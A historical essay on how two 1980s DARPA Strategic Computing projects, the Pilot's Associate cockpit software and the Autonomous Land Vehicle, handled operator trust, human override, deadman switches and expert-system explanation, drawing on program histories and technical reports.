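# Trust, Override and Explanation in 1980s Military Autonomy Programs: The Pilot's Associate and the Autonomous Land Vehicle

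## Two DARPA programs and the meaning of trust, override and explanation

Strategic Computing was a research program run from 1983 to 1993 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range, risky technology for the US Department of Defense. According to Roland and Shiman (2002), whose *Strategic Computing* is the main history of the program, it cost $1 billion beyond DARPA's existing computer research. The money went mainly into chips, parallel computers and artificial intelligence software, which DARPA hoped to combine into machines that could see, follow speech and reason. DARPA also set out to build three military systems based on that research. The builders of two of them, a self-driving land vehicle and a computer assistant for fighter pilots, had to decide, in writing or in code, when the person in charge should trust the machine, how that person could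 overrule it, and how much the machine had to explain.

### Selling the program

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, conceived Strategic Computing primarily as research. He wanted to build a "technology base" and thought it unrealistic to promise particular products by particular dates. He liked to say that demanding such promises was like asking Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had tried the idea privately on members of Congress and their aides, and was convinced that getting $600 or $700 million in new money would require a much more forceful pitch. He wanted named military systems with a schedule.

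Cooper mostly got his way. While Kahn was in the hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly arrived from Xerox, rewrite the plan. The version of 28 October, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), puts the applications first and has their needs "pull" the research. DARPA estimated the first five years at about $600 million, starting with $50 million in fiscal year 1984 and rising to $95 million and then $150 million. The applications accounted for only $6 million of the first year's budget and $27 million of the third's. Congress could picture the applications, but most of the early money still went where Kahn had wanted it.

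The applications also had to please the armed services, and DARPA's selection criteria called for a mix that involved all three. Kahn's May 1983 draft had included an underwater vehicle, but the Navy already had its own secret research in that area, so he reluctantly agreed to a land vehicle for the Army. The Navy got battle management, a group of expert systems to help fleet commanders spot threats, track the readiness of ships and draft plans. The Air Force got the pilot's assistant, and seems to have wanted it badly. It had already opened artificial intelligence laboratories, its scientists did most of the planning, and the vice commander of Tactical Air Command backed the project.

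Some computer scientists objected to the plan. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a new group that had grown out of an electronic discussion of nuclear war at Xerox, asked whether the Army's scout vehicle would soon become a robot tank, who would program its rules of engagement, and what computer could recognize friendly troops or children in its path. According to Roland and Shiman, military officers read the plan much as the group did, but approved of it. The group's opposition raised the program's standing in the Pentagon.

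### The vehicle and the associate

The Autonomous Land Vehicle was the Army's application. DARPA pictured an unmanned scout that would plan its own route, cross 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, steer around obstacles and report its findings. In August 1984 the aerospace company Martin Marietta won the main contract, worth $10.6 million over forty-two months, with another $6 million for an optional second phase. The company had built remotely operated vehicles before and owned a test site outside Denver. The University of Maryland contributed a vision system it was already developing, while Hughes and a smaller firm, Advanced Decision Systems, worked on route planning. Martin Marietta assembled an eight-wheeled fiberglass box fourteen feet long, with its sensors behind a single large opening at the front. In May 1985 the vehicle followed a paved road for a kilometer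 at about walking pace.

The Pilot's Associate started later. The 1983 plan described it so vaguely that DARPA first paid Perceptronics and other companies to work out what it might be. Their studies settled on five cooperating expert systems, one each for mission planning, the condition of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics, and communication with the pilot. According to the Good Science Project's history of the three applications, work on building the system began in 1986. Lockheed received $13.2 million for an air-to-air version and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million for an air-to-ground one. The Air Force's Wright Aeronautical Laboratory in Ohio directed the work. Each company offered to cover half the development costs because it expected an advantage in the coming competition to build the Advanced Tactical Fighter. In March 1988 Lockheed showed its version in a cockpit simulation,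 where the computers took 180 minutes to work through a 30-minute mission. The software recommended evasive action to the pilot, but it dealt with a stuck fuel valve and deployed flares itself.

The word "associate" suited this mixture. An associate is a system that does much of the range of work a human colleague does and takes some initiative, but generally follows the human's lead. The name did not specify how much initiative the software should take, or whose decision prevailed when it and the pilot disagreed.

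Both projects depended on expert systems, the most commercially successful artificial intelligence of the day. An expert system reasons with written if-then rules that programmers collect from human specialists. A cockpit system might have one rule that if fuel flow drops while the pump is working normally, then a valve is probably stuck, and another that if a valve is stuck, then the system should recalculate which airfields are within range. The program chains hundreds of such rules together until it reaches a conclusion. By DARPA's count, existing systems in 1983 had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA estimated that the land vehicle would need about 6,500 rules running at 7,000 a second.

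Because people write the rules in something close to ordinary language, the program can also print the ones it used. This is why the 1983 plan promoted "explanation" as a selling point. For an operator, an explanation is the machine's account of why it advised or did something. A list of rules technically meets that definition, and it may give an engineer everything needed to find a fault the next morning, but a pilot with four seconds to spare may get nothing from it.

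### Ten levels of autonomy

Engineers already had a way to describe how much a machine did on its own. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) had proposed it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Nobody at the time knew how to build a robot that could do such work alone, so they looked for useful arrangements between full manual control and full autonomy, and came up with ten. Their table ran to three pages, but most readers know it from a later condensed list, which goes roughly as follows.

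| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything without help |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the human agrees |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always reports to the human |
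| 8 | The computer acts, and reports only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and itself determines whether to report |
| 10 | The computer acts and takes no account of the human |

Suppose a fighter is descending toward a hillside and its computer can pull it up. At level 5, the computer proposes the maneuver and waits for the pilot to press a button. At level 6, it announces that it will pull up in two seconds, and the pilot can cancel. At level 7, it pulls up and then informs the pilot.

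If the pilot has blacked out, the aircraft hits the hill at level 5 but survives at levels 6 and 7. If the pilot is awake and flying low on purpose, level 5 requires only a glance at a display, level 6 requires a reaction within two seconds, perhaps in the middle of an attack, and level 7 ruins the attack run. No level is best in both cases, and the computer may be unable to distinguish them. Levels 6 and 7 also depend on what can be called prearranged authority, which is permission, given before the task starts, for the machine to take certain actions without asking again. Whoever switched the system on before takeoff gave that permission, which the pilot has no time to give over the hillside.

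Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, use a coarser division that is now common in military writing. A human "in the loop" must approve each action before the machine takes it. A human "on the loop" supervises and guides the machine while it acts independently. A human "out of the loop" may give some instructions at the start and then leaves the machine to act on its own.

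Some of the many criticisms of the ten levels bear directly on override. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, found that the title of the 1978 table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step." Later designers applied it to entire systems. A single level doesn't fit software like the Pilot's Associate, which operates at two different levels within the same minute when it deploys flares itself but only recommends a turn.

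Johnson and colleagues also doubt that a higher level always gives the machine more power. At level 3 the human still makes the choice, but if the computer has discarded most of the options and the human cannot see which, the computer has done much of the deciding. They point out that at level 6 in the original, the computer informs the human in time to stop it, but the table's list of possible actions does not include "stop." Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels. The levels are still useful for describing one decision at a time, as in the cockpit example, but they leave out too much to rate a whole aircraft or vehicle.

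### Trust, reliance and three kinds of override

In research on automation, trust is an operator's attitude that a machine will help achieve the operator's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the operator is exposed to harm. Reliance is what the operator does, such as leaving the machine switched on or accepting its advice. Trust and reliance go together in easy cases, but under pressure an operator may show one without the other. Hobbs and Li note that operators may rely on automation more when they have too much to do, and a pilot in that position may accept advice because there is no time to check it. A pilot may also believe a warning system is accurate and still turn it off because it keeps interrupting. A flight recorder can therefore show that a pilot relied on a system, but someone has to ask the pilot about trust. Researchers later built experiments around the difference between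 trust and reliance.

The sensible target is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable a machine is at the task in hand. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design rules from the US civil aviation regulator, the FAA, warns that people with high trust in a machine may overlook its errors. The five expert systems in the Pilot's Associate could differ in quality, so a pilot might be right to trust it on fuel but not on tactics.

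To override is to cancel or replace another party's decision. Reports on autonomous systems use the word for three different events.

- *A human cancels the machine.* This is what most people have in mind when they ask whether a system has an override. The FAA advises that automation should not be able to block a user's action and leave the user no way around it. It makes an exception for cases where the user has too little time to decide.
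- *The machine cancels the human.* The ground-collision system on today's F-16 fighters belongs here, and it falls squarely within the FAA's exception. As Hobbs and Li describe it, the system takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard, but only after the point at which a human pilot would already have acted.
- *One part of the machine cancels another.* On the land vehicle, a program named Vision turned camera images into a model of the road ahead, and a program named Reasoning checked each model against earlier ones. If the new model looked unreliable, Reasoning could substitute one that it had put together from stored data. Roland and Shiman report that this happened eighteen times in the May 1985 demonstration, mostly for less than a meter of road.

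No person took part in the eighteen overrides on the test track, so their number does not measure human control. A reader who saw the number without this context could easily think the operators had closely controlled the vehicle, so it is worth checking, for any override, which person or system overrode which.

### Requirements and aspirations

The people running a program can have firm views on trust, override and explanation without binding anyone to them. In a defense contract, a requirement is a condition that the contractor must satisfy before the government accepts the work, and it must be specific enough to test. An aspiration is something the sponsor hopes for, and a contractor who falls short of it has not breached the contract. American specifications usually use "shall" for binding requirements and "should" for recommendations.

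The FAA rules are civil rather than military, but they show how that verb can change what a designer must do. Under one rule, automated systems "shall" prevent the removal of the user from command, while the rules on manual override use only "should." A designer who followed only the binding rules would have to keep the human in command but could treat the means of overruling the machine as optional.

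Both DARPA projects had many aspirations, such as the land vehicle's goal of driving 60 kilometers an hour across open country. The vehicle's first demonstration came much closer to having a requirement, because DARPA set a distance of one kilometer on a paved road and allowed the vehicle to drive without its vision system for no more than a quarter of the way. Anyone could check the result by measuring distances, and the vehicle passed, driving 870 of its 1,016 meters under visual control. The test covered driving performance but not what an operator could do if the vehicle made a bad choice.

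The Pilot's Associate had fewer set requirements to be measured against. An Air Force scientist quoted by Roland and Shiman recalled its statement of work, the part of a contract that sets out the job, as "an almost philosophical document" without detailed requirements or specifications. The scientist meant this as praise, because the loose wording let the Air Force buy research and set objectives as discoveries came in. That was reasonable for an experimental project, but it also shifted decisions about authority to the contractor's team. If a statement of work doesn't say who may overrule whom, the engineers and the pilots who advise them have to decide while they build the software, and their answer is more likely to appear in design papers than in the contract.

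## What DARPA's 1983 plan said about human authority and explanation

Near the start of its 1983 plan, DARPA described how a computer-controlled radar had failed in a recent conflict. The radar tracked aircraft automatically, and its designers expected it to follow any maneuver. The other side owned the same model and found a way to defeat it. Its aircraft came over the horizon in groups of four and quickly split in four directions, and the radar wavered around the center of the group until it had lost them all. The fix was logically simple, but nobody in the field could program it, so engineers at home had to recreate the attack, write new software and fly it to the radar sites. Even as a crash program, this took several days.

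DARPA thought expert systems would cope better than conventional programs, which it described as "black boxes" whose workings were closed to their users. An expert system could "explain" the reasoning behind a decision (the quotation marks are DARPA's), and people could change its rules quickly when the enemy changed tactics. The explanations would help an operator judge advice before acting on it, and the ability to change rules would help whoever had to repair the program after it had gone wrong.

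### Who decides in each application

DARPA hoped that intelligent machines would leave people free to set objectives and make the important judgments. Its three applications divided the work between people and machines in quite different ways.

The land vehicle would accept a high-level goal, such as a destination, along with limits on the routes it could take, and then operate on its own. DARPA gave autonomous systems as an example of "individual machines without operators or users." The plan used scouting as its illustration, but its list of possible missions for such vehicles also included ammunition handling and weapons delivery.

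The Pilot's Associate would take over routine chores and, "when prearranged," start some actions itself. In DARPA's example, the pilot specifies both the event and the response in advance, telling the associate how sensitive the controls should be if the wing is damaged in combat. DARPA insisted that the associate would complement the pilot, not replace him. It also wanted associates to automatically exchange some of what they learned. A pilot could therefore authorize an action and later fly with software that had learned something new from another aircraft. DARPA did not discuss whether the earlier permission would still apply.

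The battle management system gave the human the most explicit decision. It would rank the enemy's likely intentions, generate courses of action, simulate the outcome of each and compare them. The commander would then select one, and the system would write the operation plan, send it out and monitor the results. The commander would still be choosing from options the system had generated, which is the weakness Johnson and colleagues found in the middle levels of the autonomy scale. The system would also modify its own rules after every phase of an engagement, so what a commander had learned about its strengths in one phase might be out of date in the next.

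| Application | What the human decides | What the machine does itself | What the machine explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land vehicle | The destination, the mission and limits on the route | Plans and revises the route, drives, identifies targets, reports back | No mention |
| Pilot's Associate | Tactical and strategic objectives, and which actions the software may start | Routine chores, early diagnosis of faults, prearranged actions | No mention |
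| Battle management | Which course of action to take | Generates and compares options, then writes and distributes the plan | Its view of enemy intentions, its forecasts and its comparison of options |

The last column is uneven because DARPA mentioned explanation five times in its two-page account of battle management and never in its accounts of the vehicle and the associate. The omission makes some sense for the vehicle, which would have nobody on board to explain anything to, but less for the associate. A pilot who has to accept or reject a recommended turn needs a reason as much as an admiral does, and has far less time to take it in. The companies that built the cockpit software had to work out for themselves what kind of explanation a pilot could use.

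### DARPA's own doubts

DARPA acknowledged that commanders were "particularly concerned" about how autonomous systems would behave in the shift from peace to war. Rules of engagement, the orders that determine when forces may fire, can change quickly in that period. Suppose they change while an unmanned vehicle is behind a hill and out of radio contact. A human scout there might at least notice that something had happened. The vehicle would keep following its old orders unless someone had given it a way to receive new ones and programmed it to put them first.

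This is a problem of override, because people have changed their minds after the machine has left. DARPA treated it mainly as a problem of computing power. It argued that existing computers could not reliably direct actions in unpredictable situations, so the country needed much better ones. The plan mentions rules of engagement again when it describes battle management. The system would consider them when comparing options, along with protecting its own forces and damaging the enemy. DARPA did not specify whether the rules were a limit that no option could break or one consideration to weigh against the others.

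Missile defense was the extreme case. DARPA expected that a defense against nuclear missiles would have to react so fast that "almost complete reliance" on automation was likely. Operators would depend on the machine for its speed whether or not they trusted it. DARPA also expected the factors affecting the decisions to be very complex and unpredictable, which were the conditions in which, by its own account, computers did worst.

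### The missing words

The public copy of the plan carries a notice that a significant number of its pages are hard to read, and the charts at the back are the worst. The readable text does not contain the words "trust," "confidence" or "override," and it describes no procedure by which a person could stop one of the three machines after it had begun to act.

The omission does not show that DARPA opposed human control. The plan was a proposal for research money, and DARPA may have assumed that engineers would add a stop button as a matter of course. But the plan was specific about other practical matters. Its loosest limits for the vehicle's computers were 15 cubic feet, 500 pounds and one kilowatt of power. DARPA evidently considered the computer's size a problem that needed research, but not the means of overruling it.

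Some passages come close to discussing trust. DARPA wanted expert systems that could reason with uncertain rules and faulty data, and it wanted the battle management system to state the uncertainty in its conclusions. An operator could use that to decide how far to rely on a particular answer. Calibrated trust also requires some record of how often the answers are right, and DARPA offered little on this. It set a 95 percent accuracy target for software that sorts and retrieves written messages, but none for advice to pilots or commanders.

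DARPA planned to judge the Pilot's Associate by comparing combat performance with and without it on instrumented flight ranges. This is a sensible test of whether the associate helps overall, but it would not show whether pilots were accepting bad advice along with the good. An associate that is usually right can raise a pilot's average score even if the pilot never questions it.

Explanation, by contrast, had a budget and a schedule. DARPA described it as something expert systems could already do, but thirty pages later listed it among the areas that needed "dramatic advances." The goal was a system that could discuss its assessments and recommendations aloud with the user, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. DARPA scheduled speech recognition on that scale for 1992, in moderate noise and with a speaker under little stress. For severe noise and high stress, the conditions of a fighter cockpit,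 its target was 200 words with strict grammar. So even if DARPA had met these targets on time, a commander might have been able to dispute the system's recommendations in conversation, but a pilot would have been limited to something closer to set phrases.

### What a list of rules explains

To illustrate what an expert system of this type could report to its user, suppose a program that helps defend an aircraft carrier has three rules.

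1. If an aircraft does not answer the ship's identification signal, then it is probably hostile.
2. If an aircraft is descending toward the carrier, then it is on an attack course.
3. If an aircraft is probably hostile and on an attack course, then recommend that fighters intercept it.

The radar picks up an aircraft descending toward the carrier. The program prompts the operator to enter whether the aircraft has answered the identification signal. The operator can type "why" to see the reason for the question. The program then displays that the answer will help determine whether the aircraft is hostile, because under rule 1 an aircraft that does not answer probably is. The operator enters that there has been no answer, and the program recommends an interception.

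The operator types "how," meaning "how did you reach that conclusion?" The program shows that rule 3 led to the recommendation. It also shows that rule 1 supplied the first condition because the aircraft did not answer, and rule 2 supplied the second because the aircraft was descending toward the ship.

The answer is useful because it records the steps the program actually took, which nobody can assume of the reasons a present-day language model writes out. An operator who knows that a friendly aircraft is returning with a damaged radio can see that rule 1 is wrong in this case and reject the advice.

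An operator without that knowledge gets much less from it. The program has no rule about damaged radios, so its answer doesn't indicate that a damaged radio would matter. It also cannot justify rule 1. The specialist who supplied the rule presumably had reasons, and may have had a particular kind of war in mind, but the programmer recorded only the rule. "Probably" might mean nine cases in ten or six in ten. The program also repeats "descending toward the carrier" as a fact, although it has only a radar reading.

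Bad input alone can do a great deal of harm. According to a note published with Borenstein's *My life as a NATO collaborator* (1989), computers at the North American air defense headquarters signaled a nuclear attack on the morning of 9 November 1979 because someone had accidentally fed simulated data from a war game into the warning system. American forces went on alert and fighters took off. The alert lasted six minutes, and one more minute would have brought in the president. An expert system reading the same data could have had a flawless list of rules and still been wrong.

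The length of an explanation is another difficulty. DARPA's eventual target for expert systems was 12,000 rules a second. At that rate, a system would take 120,000 steps in ten seconds, and a person reading one step a second would need more than 33 hours to read them all. Most of those steps would have no bearing on any one conclusion, so the answer to "how" the system reached it would be far shorter than the full record. But it might still include dozens of rules, and someone would have to decide which of them to show the operator.

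### The critics and the replies

The best-known critics of the plan were computer scientists. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces the early years of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, the group that had asked who would program a robot tank. Co-founder Severo Ornstein had begun his career on military projects, including the SAGE air defense system. Brian Cantwell Smith was the group's first president, and Lucy Suchman helped direct its Palo Alto chapter.

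In articles of 1984 and 1985, the three argued that such systems fail in situations nobody foresaw. This objection applies even to expert systems with readable rules, since someone has to foresee a situation to write a rule for it. The group's members debated, often at Suchman's prompting, whether to oppose military computing on moral or purely technical grounds. According to Finn and DuPont, the group's early public case was mostly that the government should not build the software because it was likely to contain errors, a technical argument. Ornstein was blunter about artificial intelligence. Roland and Shiman quote him describing it as "full of false promises and hype."

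Despite their tone, DARPA and its critics both recognized that a machine could fail in a situation its designers had not foreseen, as happened in the radar story. DARPA answered that people could quickly change an expert system's rules. That would help in the next engagement, once somebody had noticed and understood the failure, but it would not help the operator during the first one. DARPA may also have been optimistic about how quickly the rules could be changed. *When the world's at stake*, a much later War on the Rocks retrospective, concludes that expert systems could handle only tightly defined inputs and were difficult to update and maintain.

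The program's supporters responded to criticism but did not satisfy the critics. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky looks back on a chapter he wrote about the dispute in 1987 and recalls "blustering responses" from the Defense Department and evasions from sympathetic computer scientists. Jacky opposed the program, so this is one side's view.

Cooper, DARPA's director, gave the critics more material when Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden questioned him about President Reagan's missile defense program, which was separate from Strategic Computing. They asked how long the country would have to decide whether to fire at Soviet missiles just after launch, and whether anyone could realistically reach the president in that time. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical, which left open who would decide if the president could not, and accused Biden of turning the hearing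 into a carnival. Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him the program should not be in the hands of "a man like you." According to Roland and Shiman, Cooper privately shared the senators' distrust of missile defense and was trying to be a good soldier.

A panel of Pentagon advisers under the biologist Joshua Lederberg offered a more considered defense. Its report for the Defense Science Board, *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), endorsed all three applications and called DARPA "absolutely right" to use them to drive the research. But the panel noted that a laboratory demonstration might need 100 rules and a day to respond, while a life-or-death battlefield application would need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. Collecting those rules might cost more than the hardware and everything else combined. Its members could not agree on whether autonomous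 vehicles would be useful in combat, or on when any of the applications might be ready.

Two of them had broader doubts. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, thought the plan favored "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable." Robert Everett, the president of the Mitre Corporation, wanted a better understanding of the military's problems before more computing power. Both men had far more standing in the Pentagon than the Palo Alto group, and they nearly agreed with it about the readiness of artificial intelligence.

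Nathaniel Borenstein, a computer scientist and pacifist, disputed the idea that because the battle management system only advises, a commander can see when its rules fail to cover a situation and choose something else. He did so in 1987 at a NATO workshop in Bavaria, where he was advising on help systems for military computers. He imagined an operator who is used to asking the computer what to do and then doing it. One day there are only seconds to decide, and the computer recommends pressing the red button. If people press the button whenever the computer advises it, Borenstein argued, the machine is in control almost as completely as if no human were there. He thought an expert system made this worse, because it manipulates statements about things it does not comprehend and so cannot notice when its advice is absurd.

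Borenstein had no experiment to show that operators would behave this way, and some of what he heard at the workshop suggested otherwise. A retired British air commodore told him that senior officers were deeply skeptical of their existing computers and reluctant to rely on them in a crisis. Those computers were so hard to use that asking how many planes were at a base required a string of codes. Borenstein worried about what would happen once the machines became pleasant to consult. He asked a civilian developer whether an artificial intelligence help system was more likely than an ordinary one to produce a catastrophic error, and the man agreed that it probably was, "if you were interested in that sort of question." The officers in the room were interested, and they sided with Borenstein when one of the civilians called another of his concerns too improbable to discuss.

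## The Autonomous Land Vehicle and where its overrides lay

All eighteen overrides in May 1985 were between two of the Autonomous Land Vehicle's programs, Vision and Reasoning. A third program, Control, steered the vehicle along the path that Reasoning chose. The builders documented no other override in detail, and only one written sentence describes the arrangements for a person to stop the vehicle.

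### From camera image to steering command

*The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) describes how Martin Marietta's software worked in May 1985. The vision software combined the red, green and blue parts of a color television picture so that the pavement stood out, blurred the result to hide the gravel in the surface, and used a brightness cutoff to separate the road from everything else. It then traced the edges of the road and calculated where they lay on the ground. This produced a "scene model," a list of points along the center of the road ahead, each with a confidence score from 0 to 100.

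The score at each point depended on how close Vision's measurement of the road's width was to the actual width, which the engineers knew. If Vision measured a six-meter road as 4.5 meters wide at some point, that point scored 75. The check was quick, but it tested only width, so a six-meter strip of dirt would also have scored 100.

Reasoning then compared the new points with the path the vehicle was already following. If all the points have the same score C and lie the same distance d, in meters, from the old path, the calculation reduces to

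combined score = C × (1 − d × C / 140)

Reasoning discarded any scene model that did not score above 50. Suppose Vision's score is 90. If the new points lie half a meter from the old path, the combined score is 61 and Reasoning uses them. At 0.7 meters, the score drops to 49.5 and Reasoning discards them. Lowrie and colleagues were satisfied that this cutoff removed only the most questionable models. But the formula favors models that match the old path, so if that path was wrong, a correct model would score lower for differing from it.

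Control drove the vehicle, comparing its position and heading with the chosen path 25 times a second and correcting the steering and speed. Vision needed 2.4 seconds to process each picture, so the engineers had to work out how far the vehicle could safely go on an old one. They wanted it to stay within half a meter of the center line. By their estimate, the error began at 0.3 meters and grew by two centimeters for every meter driven, which allowed a path of ten meters. The vehicle had to cover less than that in the time Vision took to process two pictures, because it was still using one path while Vision prepared the next. At 5 kilometers an hour, the limit was 3.6 seconds per picture. Vision was fast enough, but the vehicle was always steering by a picture roughly two and a half to five seconds old.

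### Replacing Vision with a map

When Reasoning discarded a scene model, the vehicle continued along its existing path while Reasoning waited for a better model. If the vehicle neared the end of that path before one arrived, Control set a flag, and Reasoning switched to what the engineers called "vision override." It took points from a stored map of the track, arranged them to look like a scene model, and made a path from them. If the vehicle reached the end of its path without a new one, another flag brought it gently to a stop.

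People set the terms of this override before the run. Martin Marietta had the whole track surveyed to within 15 centimeters, the engineers picked the cutoff of 50, and DARPA set the one-quarter limit on blind driving. During the run, the software used this prearranged authority without human approval.

The map could not fully replace Vision. The navigation equipment drifted by about two millimeters per meter, or two meters over the full course, and a vehicle three meters wide on a six-meter road had only 1.5 meters to spare on each side. Lowrie and colleagues recognized that if the vehicle used the map alone, it could be off the road by the end. Reasoning corrected the drift by aligning the map with Vision's scene models, so the map was accurate only if Vision had been working recently.

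### The 1985 demonstrations

Lockheed Martin, Martin Marietta's successor, dates the first public run to 31 May 1985 and says 80 military and academic officials watched. According to Roland and Shiman, the vehicle took 1,060 seconds to cover the 1,016 meters. It drove 870 meters under visual control and the other 146, or 14 percent, without it. The Vision subsystem produced 238 scene models, and the Reasoning subsystem produced 227 paths.

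Most of the eighteen overrides lasted less than a meter, but the vehicle drove blind for 146 meters in total. If ten of the overrides were under a meter, the other eight must have averaged at least 17 meters. The vehicle therefore probably drove on the map for a few long stretches, which the count of eighteen doesn't show.

The speed is also lower than some accounts suggest. DARPA had asked for 5 kilometers an hour, which would have taken the vehicle around the course in about 730 seconds. Its actual time works out to 3.5 kilometers an hour. Automatic stops to wait for a new path could explain some of the difference, but the published figures do not include the number of stops. The speed was still a large advance. Gage (1995) notes in *UGV History 101* that the earlier Stanford Cart robot had taken up to fifteen minutes to move one meter.

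For the next demonstration, in November 1985, DARPA did not allow the map to take over from Vision. Lowrie and colleagues had already called vision override "an artifact of the May 1985 demonstration only." The vehicle had to reach 10 kilometers an hour on straight road, take a sharp curve at 3, stop at a T-intersection, turn around and drive the course in the other direction. The engineers added a laser scanner to measure distances and planned for the vehicle to slow down when confidence in Vision fell. The vehicle passed, though Roland and Shiman say it often behaved erratically, which the engineers blamed on the complexity of the software.

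One part of the software could still override another's result. By the end of 1985, Vision could find the road edges from either the camera or the laser, and a supervising program switched between them according to how plausible the edges looked. But both sensors measured the road in front of the vehicle, so a pass in November was better evidence that the vehicle could find its own way than a pass in May had been.

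### Who could stop the vehicle

Lowrie and colleagues gave the human operator one job, setting the mission's goals and limits. In May the goal was to follow the road for a kilometer. In their diagram of the system, the operator sends in goals and gets back the vehicle's plan and status. They describe no way for the operator to stop the vehicle or correct it on the move.

*Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985) mentions a deadman switch, "a safety device for halting unexpected or out of control trajectories." Leighty worked at the Army laboratory that managed the contract for DARPA, and Lane at the Army's tank command. The paper covers the vehicle's human interface at the end of 1985 in two sentences, one about the switch and one explaining that a "human test conductor" entered the script for the run.

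A deadman switch normally stops a machine when a person lets go of it. Leighty and Lane do not say who held this one, whether that person was on board or standing by the track, or whether the switch cut the engine or applied the brakes. These details would have mattered a good deal with an eight-ton vehicle. A switch on board needs a rider, while one at the trackside needs a radio link or a cable and a rule for what happens if the link fails.

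As the papers describe it, the person at the switch had less control over the vehicle's choices than Reasoning had over those of Vision. Reasoning could replace a bad picture of the road with a better one and keep going. The person could cancel the run, but had no documented way to tell the vehicle that the dark shape ahead was a shadow and that it should carry on.

The vehicle could also request help from its operator. In the general scheme that Leighty and Lane set out, the vehicle first looks for a way around an obstacle, then replans its whole route, and requests help only if both attempts fail. This is a sensible use of the operator's time, but the software determines when a person is needed, so a vehicle following a strip of dirt with a confidence score of 100 would not request help.

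Leighty and Lane expected the operator to receive reports on the system's status, but they describe no screen to display them. A "user-friendly command module" was still only planned. The test conductor could presumably watch the vehicle itself, which is reasonable on a test track but would be impossible if the vehicle were scouting behind a hill.

By 1987 the conductor's instructions had become more general. *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1987) describes a conductor who supplied goals, from which Reasoning generated the script. Vision still had no direct connection to the steering program, so its pictures had to pass through Reasoning first.

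The vehicle needed a stop switch. Time's *Over Hill, over Dale*, published in the summer of 1985, reported that the vehicle mistook shadows for logs and got confused at intersections. "Sometimes it has a mind of its own," Lloyd Thane, a deputy project manager at Martin Marietta, told the magazine. In early 1986 the engineers fitted a mechanism to turn the camera on curves, and the vehicle veered back and forth until it ran off the road. Roland and Shiman do not record whether anyone tried to stop it.

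### Two seconds at different speeds

If the person at the switch takes two seconds to notice a problem and act, the vehicle travels two meters at the May 1985 speed of about 1 meter per second. At the 60 kilometers per hour in DARPA's 1983 plan, or about 17 meters per second, it travels 33 meters.

How much this matters depends on how soon the vehicle leaves the road. If it starts in the middle of the Denver track and swerves by ten degrees, it crosses its 1.5 meters of spare pavement after driving about 8.6 meters. The last column of the table shows how long that takes.

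| Speed | Where it comes from | Distance in two seconds | Time to leave the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 km/h | Average in May 1985 | 1.9 m | 9 s |
| 10 km/h | Required on straight road in November 1985 | 5.6 m | 3.1 s |
| 20 km/h | Reached in October 1986 | 11 m | 1.6 s |
| 60 km/h | DARPA's 1983 target | 33 m | 0.5 s |

Stopping the vehicle by hand was a real safeguard at the speed of the first demonstration, in May 1985, when an attentive person had several seconds to spare. Eighteen months later it was a doubtful one, because at 20 kilometers an hour the vehicle would be off the pavement before the person could act, even without counting braking distance.

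The software was no quicker than the operator at these speeds. Turk and colleagues reported that Vision took just over two seconds to process each picture, and that the vehicle could travel up to 18 meters between pictures at top speed. A person watching the track might well have spotted a mistake before Vision had finished its next scene model. DARPA was funding faster computers to shorten Vision's delay, but they would not shorten the operator's, so at the speeds in the 1983 plan the vehicle would have had to catch its own mistakes.

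### Building for the next demonstration

Clint Kelly, who ran the vehicle program at DARPA, deliberately made the schedule hard. He asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve by when, and "sort of added twenty percent" to their answers. They objected, and he settled for targets that he considered too easy and they considered too difficult. Late in 1984 DARPA added the May 1985 run, six months before the planned first demonstration, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. In December 1985 it also added a yearly preview.

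Martin Marietta responded by building what the next demonstration required. It bought most of the first vehicle's parts off the shelf. It also used a road-following method called "flat earth," which assumed the ground was perfectly flat. The method was fast but inaccurate, and it failed on hills. One replacement handled hills but failed on curves, and another handled both but was too slow for the vehicle's computers. An outside observer worried that the company was cutting corners. In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, the company's staff ran more than 400 tests.

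The schedule left little time for work that the demonstrations would not test. Leighty and Lane list DARPA's yearly goals from 1985 to 1990, which cover speed, distance, obstacles, landmarks and route planning. None of them requires a person to stop the vehicle, take over from it or redirect it on the move. This may partly explain why the engineers wrote so much about the vision software and so little about the stop switch, though they may also have thought the switch too ordinary to describe.

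University researchers complained that they were supposed to test experimental software on the vehicle, but Martin Marietta was too busy preparing it for the next public run. Carnegie Mellon University therefore built its own vehicle, a converted Chevrolet van called Navlab. A person could drive it to a test site and then switch it to automatic. Chuck Thorpe, who led the road-following work there, liked to say that Navlab had "onboard graduate students." During early tests it moved at ten centimeters a second, so if a person took two seconds to react, it traveled only 20 centimeters in that time.

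### How the program ended

The vehicle did improve. In June 1986 it drove 4.5 kilometers at up to 10 kilometers an hour, including a curve that Turk and colleagues call almost a hairpin. In the summer of 1987, in a test run by a team from Hughes, the vehicle drove across open country on a route it had planned itself. Gage gives the length of that course as 600 meters and the top speed as 3 kilometers an hour. That November the vehicle averaged about 14 kilometers an hour on the road and steered around plastic trash cans.

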